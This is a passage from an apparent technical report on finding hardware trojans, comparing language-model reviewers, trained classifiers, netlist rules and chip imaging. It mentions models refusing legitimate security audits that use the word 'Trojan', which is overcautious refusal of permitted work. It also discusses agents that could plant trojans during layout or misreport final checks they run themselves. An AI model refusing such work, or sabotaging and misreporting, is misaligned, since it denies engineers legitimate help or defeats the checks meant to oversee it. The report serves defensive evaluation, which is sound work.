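- Time-outs belong in a range. HW2VEC caught none of the 14 GHOST trojans and left five undecided, so with unlimited time it would have caught between 0% and 36% of them.

- Retraining can make a test easier or harder to interpret. A reader should check whether the training data included the same host designs, trojans from the same language model, or the same types of trojan. A detector that has seen all three may do much worse on a new supplier's code, while one that has seen none of them may improve a lot with better data.

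- Small samples can't support strong claims. To show with 95% confidence that a detector misses fewer than about 10% of trojans, researchers need at least 29 independent trojans and no misses. Several trojans in one host design count for less than the same number in different designs.

- False alarms need their own test. The most informative one runs the detector on the clean original of every infected design, since a detector that flags both versions has not detected the trojan. To show at the same confidence that fewer than 1% of clean designs set off an alarm, researchers need about 300 independent clean designs and no alarms.

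## Language models as reviewers of hardware code, and the cost of false alarms

A language model can work on the text of the RTL, most of which graph-based detectors lose. An engineer can also give it the specification, so it may notice logic that serves no stated purpose. Rare triggers are less of a problem than in simulation, because a comparison with a 128-bit constant appears in the code even if it is almost never true.

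The simplest way to use a language model as a checker is to give it the RTL and ask whether anything is wrong and which lines are suspect. The alternative is to train a small classifier on the model's embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that represent each token and reflect the text around it. Given enough labelled examples, the classifier can learn which patterns in the embeddings go with trojans. It returns only a label or a score, whereas a model that answers in words also gives a reason that an engineer can check.

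### Fourteen trojans and no clean designs

In *TrojanWhisper*, Faruque, Jamieson and colleagues (2024) gave the 14 valid GHOST trojans to three models of the time. The prompt included a list of typical signs of triggers and payloads, which a language model had compiled from Trust-Hub. The researchers then repeated the test after having a model rename the variables, add redundant logic and restructure the control logic without changing what each circuit does.

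| Original code → altered code | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trojans found, of 14 | 14 → 12 | 14 → 14 | 14 → 12 |
| Reports of trojans that weren't there | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 4 → 6 |
| Lines named as trigger that were correct | 98% → 86% | 82% → 73% | 72% → 72% |
| Lines named as payload that were correct | 32% → 20% | 46% → 33% | 33% → 25% |

Faruque and colleagues call the last two measures "coverage", but their formula divides the number of correct lines by the number of lines the model named. GPT-4o's 98% therefore means that it rarely named a wrong line as part of a trigger, but it could still have missed most of the trigger. Payloads were much harder to locate, probably because a payload can be an ordinary-looking assignment, while a trigger needs an unusual comparison or counter.

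Two models had perfect precision and recall on the original code, but the test contained no clean designs, so the results give no false-alarm rate. The only possible false alarm was an extra trojan reported in a file that already had one. A model that assumed every file contained exactly one trojan and named the strangest lines could have got a perfect score. The results do show that these models could find something suspicious in code they had been told to suspect, which the graph-based detector HW2VEC did not manage on the same trojans.

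### Newer models on ordinary bugs

The closest evidence on models from 2026 concerns accidental bugs. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) contains 114 pairs of Verilog modules, each pair with one correct and one buggy implementation of the same specification. Language models introduced 97 of the bugs by mistake, and people planted the other 17. Each of twelve models saw the specification and one module at a time and had to decide, without tools, whether the module was correct.

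| Reviewer | Bugs missed | Correct modules rejected | Bugs caught for the right reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.5% | 1.8% | 96.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.9% | 5.3% | 99.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0% | 13.2% | 97.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5% | 28.9% | 92.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.8% | 58.8% | 90.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.3% | 41.2% | 41.2% |

Eleven of the twelve models missed at most 3.5% of the bugs, so their miss rates differ little. The share of correct modules they rejected ranged from 2% to 59%. Some rejections came from misapplied Verilog rules. Gemini 3.8 Flash, for example, rejected a working multiplier on the grounds that a shift would lose the upper bits, although Verilog widens the values to fit their destination. In other cases, the models rejected modules for not meeting timing or reset requirements that weren't in the specification.

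GPT-4.1 rejected far fewer correct modules when Mahmud asked for its reasoning before the verdict instead of after. The rate of false alarms was still 19.3%, and the share of bugs it missed rose from 1.8% to 8.8%. GPT-4.1 mini's misses rose from 2.6% to 14%. Missing more bugs to get fewer false alarms may be worthwhile for ordinary bugs, which later tests can still catch, but it is less so for trojans, which are built to pass those tests.

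Other reviewing systems also raise many false alarms. According to *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (2026), an agent system called MARVEL reported 51 security findings, of which 19 were vulnerabilities, 14 were warnings and 18 were hallucinated. A model may also refuse to review a module, which leaves it undecided, as a scan that times out does. Knechtel and colleagues describe tests in which models refused legitimate security audits because the request contained words such as "Trojan".

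Mahmud's miss rates may not carry over to trojans, because all of his bugs make a testbench fail and his modules have at most 134 lines. A trojan's trigger could be easier to spot than these bugs, since nothing in the specification explains it, or harder, if its author has disguised it.

One of Mahmud's comparisons suggests that trojans inserted on request are an easy test. For 42 of the designs, he also tested the models on faulty versions made by changing a single operator or value in correct code. The twelve models together missed 9 of 504 such faults, but 28 of 504 bugs that language models had written in the same designs. His explanation is that the single change stands out, while a model's own bug sits in code generated to look right. A trojan added to a finished design might stand out too. If so, a flaw that a model writes into a module from the start would be harder to find than the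 published trojans.

### What TrojanLoC's classifier may have learned

Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *TrojanLoC*, trained classifiers to detect trojans from a language model's embeddings of hardware code. They took about 4,000 clean designs from VeriGen and had GPT-4.1 write four infected versions of each, over 17,000 in total, with trojans that corrupt results, leak data, stop the circuit or slow it down. They ran each module through a language model fine-tuned on RTL and averaged the embeddings of all the module's tokens. A small network compressed the average to 128 numbers, and a set of decision trees used these to label the module clean or infected.

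Xiao and colleagues trained their classifiers on 80% of the data and tested them on the rest. Their best classifiers reached an F1 of 0.99 for infected modules. Another classifier judged whether each line belonged to a trojan, using the embeddings of that line, its neighbours and the whole module. Its best F1 was 0.93, the average of 0.89 for trojan lines and 0.96 for clean ones.

About 80% of the modules were infected, so even flagging everything would score 0.89. Xiao and colleagues don't report a false-alarm rate, but it follows roughly from their other figures. If the classifier catches 99% of infected modules with precision P, the share of clean modules it flags is

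0.8 × 0.99 × (1/P − 1) / 0.2.

The reported precision is 98% or 99%, depending on the classifier, which gives a false-alarm rate of about 8% or 4%, respectively. Rounding makes these false-alarm rates imprecise, but they are well above what one might expect from an F1 of 0.99.

The paper doesn't report whether all five versions of a design, one clean and four infected, were kept together in either the training or the test data. If the researchers divided the modules at random, 99.8% of the test modules had at least one other version in the training data (1 − 0.2⁴). This would make trojan lines much easier to locate, because most of a test module's clean lines would already have appeared in training with the label "clean", so an unfamiliar line would probably be part of the trojan. The model would not have this advantage with a purchased block, which has no other versions in the training data.

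The classifiers' familiarity with the designs can't fully explain TrojanLoC's result for whole modules. The training modules most similar to a clean original would usually be its infected versions, so a classifier that copied the label of its nearest match would flag most originals. TrojanLoC's classifiers passed more than 90% of the clean originals, so they must have learned something that distinguishes these from GPT-4.1's infected versions.

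The classifier may be detecting the trojan, or it may be detecting GPT-4.1's way of writing Verilog, since GPT-4.1 produced every infected file and none of the clean ones. Xiao and colleagues used a script to remove comments about the trojans and replace suggestive names, so the classifier can't simply match keywords. But the script doesn't remove habits of spacing, ordering or phrasing, which embeddings can also capture.

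The line scores suggest that GPT-4.1 changed a good deal of each file. Both F1 scores count the same errors, so together they reveal the ratio of correctly labelled trojan lines to correctly labelled clean lines:

(0.89 / 0.11) / (0.96 / 0.04) ≈ 0.34.

Trojan lines therefore make up about a quarter of the test set. The average module has around 112 lines, and an average infected module would have about 35 trojan lines. Either these trojans are large, or the labels include lines that GPT-4.1 merely rewrote. Xiao and colleagues also say that true trojan lines consistently appear in the 3–5% of lines that the classifier ranks as most suspicious. In a module of 112 lines, that is at most six lines, so an engineer who checked only those could find part of a 35-line trojan but not all of it.

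A classifier that had learned to recognize GPT-4.1's style would be useless to a company that uses GPT-4.1 to write all its RTL, since it would flag every module. Researchers could check for this problem by having GPT-4.1 add a harmless feature to each clean design and counting how many the classifier flags. They could also test the classifier on trojans that GPT-4.1 didn't write, in designs that don't appear in any version in the training data. Xiao and colleagues report neither test.

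GPT-4o was also tested without training on the paper's examples, so it could not have learned their style from the labels. It caught 94% of the trojans, and its precision of 99% implies that it flagged about 4% of the clean modules. This result is weaker than an F1 of 0.99 but easier to trust on new code.

### When the author and the reviewer are similar models

A company might use the same model, or two closely related ones, to write and review RTL. Both the writer and the reviewer could then make the same error about Verilog or misinterpret the same sentence in a specification. The risk may be greatest for a method such as FLAG, which Knechtel and colleagues describe. FLAG looks for faulty lines partly by checking for tokens to which a language model assigns low probability, and a model will usually assign high probability to its own code, including the faults.

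The few results on trojans show that models can catch at least some trojans written by themselves or a related model. Gemini 1.5 Pro had written five of the 14 GHOST trojans, and in TrojanWhisper it found all 14, both before and after the alterations. GPT-4o caught 94% of the trojans that GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, wrote for Xiao and colleagues. Neither experiment shows whether an unrelated reviewer of equal ability would have done better. In both, people openly asked models to write trojans and to look for them, so the results provide little evidence about a model that has learned to hide something.

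Mahmud's test also can't show whether models review bugs from their own family differently, because its language-model bugs came from Qwen2.5-Coder models and none of his twelve reviewers belongs to the Qwen family. He does report a related bias. When GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the reviewers' explanations without knowing which model had written them, each rated those from its own family more favourably, by up to nine percentage points in Claude's case.

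Models from different companies can also overlook the same fault. Gemini 3.1 Pro missed only one bug in the test, and the combined results show that Claude Haiku 5.5 missed it too. If Haiku's four misses had fallen at random, there would have been a 3.5% chance that they included this bug. The bug was a reset that acts immediately, although the specification said that all the registers change on the clock edge. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 rejected the module, but only because they objected to a legal line elsewhere in it, so four models from three companies overlooked the reset. Choosing a reviewer from another company is sensible, but it doesn't make the reviewer independent.

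A proper test would have several models write both clean modules and modules containing trojans, and then have each model review all of them. Researchers could then check whether a model misses more trojans written by its own family than expected from its general ability and the difficulty of those trojans. None of the studies above did this, and none had a poisoned model review its own output.

### What false alarms cost

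Suppose a reviewer flags 99% of infected modules and 1% of clean ones, and that one module in 1,000 is infected. Out of 100,000 modules, 100 are infected, and the reviewer flags 99 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 clean modules. Only 99 of the 1,098 alarms, about 9%, are real.

A clean chip with 500 modules would set off five false alarms on average. If the alarms are independent, the chance that the chip sets off none is 0.7%, so the company learns almost nothing from seeing at least one alarm.

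Suppose also that an engineer needs four hours to understand a flagged module and decide whether it is harmless. The real time will vary a lot with the module and with how precisely the reviewer locates the problem. On this assumption, the company's engineers spend 20 hours on each clean chip and about 44 hours for each trojan that the reviewer flags. Running the model costs very little by comparison. In TrojanWhisper, GPT-4o cost less than one cent per design, or about four dollars for 500.

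The measured false-alarm rates are mostly higher than 1%. If they applied to this chip, Claude Haiku 5.5 would raise about nine false alarms, which would take 35 hours to clear, and Gemini 3.8 Flash would raise 66, which would take 263 hours. GPT-4.1 would flag 294 of the 500 modules, and clearing them would take one person over half a year of working time. False alarms from TrojanLoC's classifiers would take 80 to 160 hours to clear. Mahmud's models were used to find any departure from the specification, so a prompt about trojans alone might produce fewer alarms, or it might produce more if mentioning trojans lowers a model's threshold for flagging a module.

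One infected module in 1,000 is a very pessimistic assumption, since it means about 39% of chips this size contain a trojan. If the rate were one in a million, only about one alarm in 10,000 would be real. Checking the alarms would still take 20 hours per chip, because nearly all the work comes from clean modules. An engineer would clear the alarms on about 2,000 chips for every chip that contained a trojan, and would probably give the last alarm less attention than the first. If the reviewer flags 99% of trojans but people recognise only 80% of those, the whole process catches 79%.

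False alarms can also outnumber real detections within a design that is known to contain a trojan. In 30 Trust-Hub netlists used by *Explainability Methods for Hardware Trojan Detection* (2026), 358 gates belong to trojans and 56,601 don't. A tool that flagged 99% of the trojan gates and 1% of the others would flag about 920 gates, of which 566 would be harmless. Inspecting those 920 would still be far less work than inspecting all 57,000 or so.

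### Adding a second check

A company can reduce the time its engineers spend on false alarms by having a second reviewer examine the modules that the first one flagged. An engineer then checks only the modules that both flagged. The table assumes that each reviewer alone has the same 99% and 1% rates, that one module in 1,000 is infected, and that each alarm takes four hours to clear.

| Rule for calling an engineer | Trojans caught | False alarms per clean chip | Alarms that are real | Hours per clean chip |
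|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer flags the module | 99% | 5 | 9% | 20 |
| Both flag it, with independent errors | 98% | 0.05 | 91% | 0.2 |
| Both flag it, but share half of their false alarms | 98% | 2.5 | 16% | 10 |
| Either flags it, with independent errors | 99.99% | 10 | 5% | 40 |

An independent second reviewer cuts the work of checking false alarms by a factor of 100 and misses only one more trojan in 100. If the second reviewer repeats half of the first one's false alarms, most of this benefit disappears.

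Asking the same model again is a poor second check. Mahmud had three models answer each question five times, with random variation switched on, and 93–94% of the modules got the same verdict every time. A majority vote of the five answers was no more accurate than a single answer.

A pair of different models did better. Claude Haiku 5.5 alone rejected two of the 114 correct modules and Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected six, but they had only one rejection in common. All twelve models rejected that module, with some justification, because its specification contradicts the reference design. Apart from this case, requiring both models to reject a module eliminated the false alarms. With so few modules, the pair's true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 2.6%. The pair missed four of the 114 bugs, the same number as Haiku alone.

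Mahmud suggests simulating modules on which reviewers disagree. This works for his bugs because they all fail a testbench, but a trojan is designed to pass. If a company treats a successful simulation as proof of a false alarm, it will dismiss correct warnings about trojans. A better check is to test the reviewer's specific claim. If a model flags a certain comparison as changing an output, an engineer can use a solver to find inputs that make the comparison true, then simulate the design with them. This check can also expose a hallucinated trigger, and its errors are unlikely to coincide with those of a language model.

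## What checks on source code leave open in the netlist, the layout and the silicon

Even after a design's RTL has passed every simulation and proof and reviewers have cleared every alarm, someone could still change the circuit during synthesis, physical design or manufacture.

To catch flaws introduced after the source code is checked, engineers compare each later version of the design with the one before it. An equivalence check compares the netlist with the RTL. A layout-versus-schematic (LVS) check uses the shapes in the layout to work out how the transistors are connected, then compares the result with the netlist. After manufacture, a laboratory can photograph a chip with an electron microscope and compare the images with the layout. If all these comparisons are complete and find no differences, a conclusion about the logic in the RTL also holds for the silicon. But each comparison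 needs both versions, and many buyers have only the later one.

### Ten known trojans in a netlist

A firm that buys a block as a netlist may never see its RTL. For the 2025 CAD Contest at ICCAD, a yearly competition in chip-design software, Cadence set teams the problem of finding trojans in netlists without a trusted original. *Demystifying Gate-Level Localization of RTL Trojans* (Nader Tehrani, Davoodi and Topaloglu, 2026) describes the contest and presents LoRD, a program that did better than the leading teams on the same test cases.

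The contest used ten types of trojan, eight from Trust-Hub and two from industrial arithmetic circuits. Each trojan was in the RTL, and synthesis then merged its gates with the rest of the circuit. Teams could study the RTL of all ten types, along with 30 labelled netlists. The organisers scored the teams' programs on 60 hidden netlists, 40 infected and 20 clean. A correct verdict earned two points. On an infected netlist, a team could earn up to one more point, equal to its F1 score for identifying the trojan's gates.

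| | Precision for trojan gates | Recall | F1 | Clean netlists passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRD | 0.965 | 0.963 | 0.957 | 95% |
| Top five teams, average | 0.861 | 0.915 | 0.886 | 70% |
| Language-model baseline | 0.204 | 0.831 | 0.254 | Not tested |

LoRD, a set of hand-written rules, averaged 2.957 of 3 points on the infected netlists, so it must have recognised all 40 as infected. It processed the 60 cases in under a minute on a desktop computer, although the contest allowed 30 minutes for each. The baseline is a small language model that Nader Tehrani and colleagues trained on the public netlists. About four in five of the gates it flagged were harmless.

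False alarms were the teams' main weakness. The top five teams flagged 30% of the clean netlists on average. LoRD flagged one of the 20, but with so few clean netlists its actual false-alarm rate could be as high as about 22%. Every team in the contest also flagged that netlist. Either it contains ordinary logic that closely resembles one of the trojans, or it is mislabeled.

LoRD's lead may be smaller than it looks, because the contest published only the average for its top five teams on infected netlists, and the best team may have come closer to LoRD. At an intermediate stage, the organisers also released results that revealed which of the hidden netlists were infected, though not with which trojan. Nader Tehrani and colleagues say they chose the thresholds in their rules using the public netlists and then left them unchanged.

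### Why the rules say little about new trojans

LoRD has nine rules for ten types of trojan, because two similar types share a rule. One rule looks for a chain of flip-flops that generates pseudo-random bits, and then for gates that mix those bits with other signals, because one of the trojans leaks a key this way. The rule allows for different chain lengths and kinds of gate, so it still works after synthesis has rearranged the circuit.

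All 40 infected netlists contain one of the same ten types of trojan, with variations such as different constants or bus widths. The contest therefore tests whether a program can recognise new versions of trojans its developers have already studied. A trojan that leaks a key without a pseudo-random chain wouldn't match this rule, and it might not match any of the other eight. Some of the rules also rely on how wires are named in the contest's netlists, and other companies may name wires differently.

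To test detection of new trojans, the organisers could withhold one of the ten types completely. Developers would write rules or train models on the other nine, and the test would use the withheld type. LoRD's shared rule comes closest to such a test, but it is weak evidence because the two trojans have very similar code.

Training a detector on examples doesn't remove the problem. *Netlist‑Level Design and Evaluation of Stealthy Hardware Trojans* reports 99.26% accuracy at separating clean from infected benchmark netlists, but benchmark circuits are much smaller than many commercial ones. In *Automated Hardware Trojan Insertion in Industrial-Scale Designs*, Popryho, Pal and Partin-Vaisband (2025) generated trojan-like patterns in netlists of industrial size, and representative graph-based detectors failed to find them. The patterns were built to have the same statistical properties as a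 working trojan but leave the circuit's function unchanged, so none of the structures the detectors missed was a working trojan.

A company that owns the verified RTL doesn't need such detectors to find a trojan added during synthesis, because an equivalence check should expose it. The detectors are more useful for purchased netlists. They may also catch a trojan that the RTL reviewers missed, if it resembles a known type.

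### Physical effects that are absent from RTL

RTL gives the value of each register after each clock tick. It contains no voltages, currents, temperatures or wire lengths, so two chips with the same RTL can differ in ways that affect security. A signal may arrive late on one chip when it is hot. One chip may draw slightly more power when a key bit is 1 than when it is 0, which can reveal the key to someone who measures the supply current. Wires that run side by side can disturb each other even if the RTL shows no connection between them. Engineers check timing and power on the layout, but mostly against limits chosen for speed and reliability, not security.

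A physical effect can also trigger a trojan. The best-known example is A2, which Yang, Hicks and colleagues presented in 2016. *LATENT* (Chaudhuri, Chaudhuri and Chakrabarty, 2025) describes it as occupying unused space in a processor's finished layout. A capacitor gains charge each time a certain rare operation occurs, and the payload activates when the charge reaches a threshold. RTL cannot describe a gradual build-up of charge, so even the most careful review of the processor's RTL would not find the trojan. LVS could reveal the extra components, but only if someone ran it on the layout the factory used.

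Researchers have since found ways to detect A2 and related trojans, for example with sensors that pick up unusual currents. Chaudhuri and colleagues point out that these trojans have similar structures, so methods that detect them may not detect others. LoRD's rules have the same limitation.

To get more varied test cases, Chaudhuri and colleagues had a language model insert trojans into analogue circuits, which work with continuous voltages instead of ones and zeros. Engineers design such circuits directly from transistors and other components, so there is usually no RTL to check. On average, the trojans were active over 15.74% of the input voltage range and reduced performance by 11.3% when active. They are far easier to activate than a digital trojan with a 128-bit trigger, since an engineer who tried 100 evenly spaced voltages across the range would activate an average one about 16 times.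 Recognising the sabotage would be harder, because an 11% loss of performance could also come from a mediocre design.

### Comparing a chip with its layout

In 2023, Puschner, Moos and colleagues tested whether microscope images can reveal changes made to a chip at the factory (*Red Team vs. Blue Team*). They used four chips, one each from the 90, 65, 40 and 28 nm generations of manufacturing technology. Smaller numbers mean newer, denser chips. Nobody can add a trojan to a finished chip, so one researcher altered the design files instead, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting Manipulations in Microchips*. The others then had to find the differences between the files and the chips without knowing what or where they were.

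Each file had ten alterations at random positions. In four places, the chip contained a logic cell (a small ready-made circuit, such as a NAND gate) where the altered file showed only filler. In the other six, it contained a different logic cell from the one in the file. The researchers removed the silicon from the back of each chip, imaged the lowest layers and had a program compare every cell with its label.

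*Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) later analysed the same images with a different method, which compares the positions of vias, the vertical metal connections that appear as bright dots.

| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells on the chip | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Added cells found, 2023 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
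| False alarms for added cells, 2023 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 17 |
| Replaced cells found, 2023 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False alarms for replaced cells, 2023 | 136 | 6 | 11 | 343 |
| Replaced cells found, 2026 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| False alarms for replaced cells, 2026 | 30 | Over 5,000 | 16 | 91 |

The 2023 method found 37 of the 40 alterations and raised 517 false alarms among 3.4 million cells (about 0.015%). Dust or debris caused 161 of the false alarms. An engineer can clear many such alarms by looking at the pictures, which takes much less work than understanding a flagged RTL module. Imaging took 23 to 53 hours per chip, and the comparison took another two to five.

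The 2026 method found all 24 replaced cells, including the three the earlier one missed. Dorschel and colleagues write that it also reduces false alarms on three of the four chips, but by their counts it does so on only two. On the 65 nm chip, it misidentified bright spots in the images as vias thousands of times.

These detection rates apply to cells chosen at random, but a real attacker could choose replacements that look like the originals. In all four cell libraries, Dorschel and colleagues found cells with different functions that look nearly or completely alike from the back. The 28 nm library has five pairs with identical via patterns, and both methods usually fail to notice when one cell of such a pair replaces the other. Better images of the same kind wouldn't help much, since the vias are in the same places. Dorschel and colleagues expect this problem to be worse in still newer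 generations, though they have data from only one library per generation.

They also showed that such a swap can do serious harm. Replacing two or three cells in the layout of an open-source processor was enough to make it treat all software as fully privileged. They did not manufacture the altered design. This trojan has no trigger, so an ordinary test of the privilege rules would expose it. A trojan with a rare trigger would need more replacements.

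The defence adds little area if the designer applies it before synthesis. Dorschel and colleagues barred the nine cell types in the five identical-looking pairs from a 28 nm design, which increased its area by 0.013%. An attacker could still insert a barred cell, but it should show up in the images because none of the design's own cells would look like it.

Imaging destroys the chip, so a company can examine only samples and has to assume the rest are the same. Imaging also can't reveal a trojan that was already in the layout, because the chip and the layout will match. Both studies assume that the design was clean when it left the designers. Some changes to the chemical treatment of the silicon alter a circuit's behaviour without leaving an obvious trace in ordinary images, and Dorschel and colleagues excluded these from their study.

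### Testing a chip without its design

The buyer of an off-the-shelf processor has no RTL or netlist, and no layout to compare with the images. Hasan and colleagues designed COVERT's test programs for such buyers but tried them only on open-source processors in a simulator. They checked whether an event had occurred by reading a recording of the processor's internal signals. Someone testing a real chip would normally see only its outputs, so they might not know whether a program had reached its target.

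The programs target rare events found in the RTL of a different processor, so they can't target anything that exists only in the purchased chip's layout, such as the capacitor in A2. Hasan and colleagues acknowledge that coverage may fall if the purchased processor has features that their sample design lacks.

Testing silicon is much faster than simulation. A chip that runs a billion tests per second needs about 13 seconds for a 95% chance of activating a 32-bit trigger, compared with 15 days at 10,000 simulated tests per second. A 64-bit trigger would still take about 1,750 years. Engineers can also vary the chip's temperature and supply voltage. Any trojan can respond to those changes, whether it came from the RTL, the layout or the factory.

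### Agents that do physical design

Language models are starting to do the design work that follows the RTL. Verkor's agent took VerCore to a layout file, and Cadence's problem in CAD Contest's *Contest Problems* (2026) covers using language models to explore and transform netlists. An agent with this kind of access could change a design after every RTL check has finished.

*OpenLayout* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a group of agents that take a netlist through layout with "no human in the loop". The agents plan the work, run a commercial layout program, diagnose errors and adjust settings. Using Gemini 3.1 Pro, they attempted ten designs of 176 to about 1.5 million cells and averaged 53 exchanges with the layout program per design.

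Six of the ten layouts ended with no manufacturing-rule violations and every signal on time. The three largest designs still had 19, 85 and 125 violations. A small serial port with 368 cells met the manufacturing rules but missed its timing target. On separate tasks that each require a few commands, Gemini alone passed 18.9% with one attempt per task, and Gemini inside OpenLayout passed 80.0%. Li and colleagues compare the 18.9% with OpenLayout's pass rate of 84.4%, which allows five attempts per task.

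OpenLayout does not yet support LVS. For sabotage, this gap is more serious than the remaining rule violations, because a factory would probably reject a layout that breaks its rules, but an extra connection can obey all of them. The agents also make many legitimate changes. On the large processor Open910, cells filled 58.4% of the available area after placement and 73.1% at the end. Most of the additions are presumably buffers that strengthen signals and larger versions of existing gates. Nobody could check that many changes by eye, and a few malicious gates would not visibly change the total. An equivalence check on the final netlist, followed by LVS, could separate the changes that preserve the logic from those that don't.

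Other agents work on narrower parts of the job or on the design software itself. In *PDAGENT-BENCH* (2026), a small model places large blocks such as memories and roughly matches or beats specialised programs on timing. *Automated QoR improvement in OpenROAD with coding agents* (2026) describes an agent that edits the source code of OpenROAD, an open-source layout program. Its changes must pass software tests and trial runs that measure timing and rule violations. A flaw in a layout program could affect every chip designed with it, and the trial runs do not establish that a layout contains only the intended circuit.

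None of these projects tests for sabotage, and no published experiment seems to test whether an agent would plant a trojan while doing physical design. The nearest work is a 2023 contest between human teams, in which ISPD, a conference on physical design, asked participants to make layouts harder to tamper with after the design is finished. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* (2025) reports on the attacks and defences. The attackers in that contest wanted to insert trojans, so the results can't show what an agent would do when asked for an ordinary layout.

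Such an experiment would be easier to grade than one on RTL, because a layout agent always starts from a netlist, which can serve as the trusted original. Researchers could give the agent a verified netlist, ask for an ordinary layout under varied conditions, and use established tools to check for changes in the logic. They would have to run those tools themselves, on copies the agent can't edit, because an agent that also ran the final checks could misreport the results. Changes that affect only power, delay or interference between wires would need separate measurements, and the RTL gives no reference values for these.

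## How far findings on backdoored software carry over to hardware code

In experiments on ordinary software, researchers have had language models write working programs with hidden backdoors while checkers tried to catch them. Experiments on hardware are few and small (GHOST produced 14 valid trojans and CITADEL 15), so anyone who has to judge RTL written by a model will be tempted to borrow conclusions from software. Those conclusions apply to RTL only if it also meets the conditions behind them:

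1. The checker can run the code and test it.
2. The checker knows the language as well as the author does.
3. The customer uses the same thing that the checker examined.
4. If the checker misses a flaw, someone can repair it later.
5. The checker can pass suspect work to a competent person.
6. A model that someone told to sabotage its work resembles one that does so unasked.

Software doesn't always meet these conditions either, so what matters is whether RTL meets them better or worse.

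### Running and testing the code

Single modules are easy to test. At 10,000 tests per second, 100,000 tests take ten seconds.

Whole chips are much slower to test than programs. A program under test usually runs on the same kind of processor and at the same speed as it will in use, but a simulated chip runs far below its real speed. *The EDA Primer* (Wong, Patel and Kundojjala, 2026), an introduction to chip-design software, reports that one run of the full test suite for a complex chip can take thousands of processor core-hours. For faster runs, teams load the RTL onto an emulator, a large array of field-programmable chips that imitates the design and runs at about 50 MHz, roughly 1,000 times faster than software simulation.

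By these figures, software simulation runs at about 50,000 clock ticks per second. One second of a 2 GHz chip's operation then takes 11 hours to simulate and 40 seconds to emulate. If a trojan activates only after an hour of continuous operation, reaching it takes 40 hours on an emulator and about four and a half years on a simulator. Someone testing a program for the same flaw could run it for an hour.

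Emulators are good for finding flaws triggered by long waits or realistic use, since teams can start an operating system on them months before the chip exists. They help much less when the trigger is a rare data value, because running 1,000 times as many tests in the same time only makes up for about ten more bits in the trigger.

The way engineers generate tests also limits which flaws they find. According to Wong and colleagues, engineers usually define legal input, such as valid packet formats and address ranges, and a tool then generates millions of random inputs within those limits. This works well for accidental bugs, but it can't activate a flaw that responds only to an illegal packet unless someone lifts the limits for some tests.

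### The checker's knowledge of Verilog

Ghimire and colleagues name the relative scarcity of public hardware code for fine-tuning as a significant obstacle for language models in chip design. This scarcity could make models worse at Verilog than at Python or C. Benchmark scores can't show whether they are worse, because the hardware and software benchmarks use different tasks, and a gap in scores may only reflect how hard those tasks are.

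The study of six hardware languages that Knechtel and colleagues review at least used the same tasks for every language. Two of the languages resemble ordinary software languages. PyMTL3 is based on Python, and HLS-C is a form of C that a tool can turn into a circuit. Results for both were among the worst, which Knechtel and colleagues blame on scarce training data. They add that the HLS-C circuits often handled their start and done signals in a way that standard testbenches couldn't work with, so the tests may have caused some of the failures.

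The models were trained on a great deal of ordinary C, but this didn't help them much when designing circuits, so knowing a language's grammar is evidently not enough to design circuits in it. The study compares hardware languages with one another, so it can't show that models are worse at reviewing Verilog than Python.

For catching sabotage, the difference in ability between the model that writes the code and the model that checks it matters more than how able either one is. Hardware code to train on is scarce, which limits both models, though not always equally. If a firm fine-tunes a model on its confidential designs and has a general-purpose model check the output, the model writing the code has the advantage. Fine-tuning the checker instead would give the checker the advantage.

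Some of Mahmud's reviewers misapplied Verilog's rules, but a reviewer that can use a simulator doesn't have to rely on its memory of those rules. To measure any remaining disadvantage in reviewing Verilog, researchers could give the same reviewer the same function in Python and in Verilog, with the same planted fault and the same number of clean copies. No published study seems to have done this.

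### From the checked code to the chip

Software has its own gap between what people review and what customers run. Programmers usually compile code written in languages like C before releasing it, and a compromised compiler can add a backdoor that no review of the source will find. Hardware code goes through more such steps. After synthesis, layout programs build the network that distributes the clock signal, add test circuits, resize gates and reroute wires.

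Chip teams check these steps more strictly than most software teams check their compilers. Few software teams ever prove that a compiled program matches its source. Wong and colleagues write that they run an equivalence check after every major translation step and every late design change.

Some circuits added after review deliberately give the chip new functions. For example, test engineers connect its flip-flops into long scan chains so that factory equipment can load values and read them back. The reviewed RTL often has no scan chains. To compare it with the later netlist, engineers typically set the equivalence checker to assume that test mode is off, so a passing result doesn't cover the chip's behavior in test mode. If the chip stores secret keys, someone has to check separately that an outsider can't turn test mode on.

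Values that designers leave open are another source of differences. Simulators show them as X (unknown), but on the chip each is either 0 or 1. In Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets*, Ashish Darbari of the verification company Axiomise warns that engineers who introduce X values to save power can make a block vulnerable to trojans, because the finished circuit may then allow unintended access.

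Hardware teams do have a clear point at which to review the design. Once verification meets its targets, the team freezes the RTL and can then change it only through a formal engineering change order, which requires new verification. But these changes come late and under deadline pressure. A bug fix is also meant to change the design's behaviour, so an equivalence check can't show that the fix is safe, and someone has to read the change itself.

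Wong and colleagues estimate that only 20–30% of the RTL in most large chips is new in-house logic, and the rest is reused or licensed. A good result for model-written modules doesn't cover the rest of the chip's RTL, changes at the factory, or the physical effects that RTL leaves out.

### Repair after tape-out

A software company that finds a backdoor in its product can often send customers a corrected version within days, but a chip company has to manufacture new chips.

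Repairs become slow even before tape-out. A Cadence director told Tom's Hardware that some tools used after the RTL stage run for days or weeks. If a reviewer finds a trojan in the RTL after these tools have run, the team may have to run them again.

After tape-out, the company may also need new masks, the patterned plates through which a factory prints each layer of a chip. SemiAnalysis' *The Dark Side of the Semiconductor* gives the cost of a full set for different generations of manufacturing technology:

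| Generation | Cost of a full mask set |
|---|---|
| 90 to 45 nm | Hundreds of thousands of dollars |
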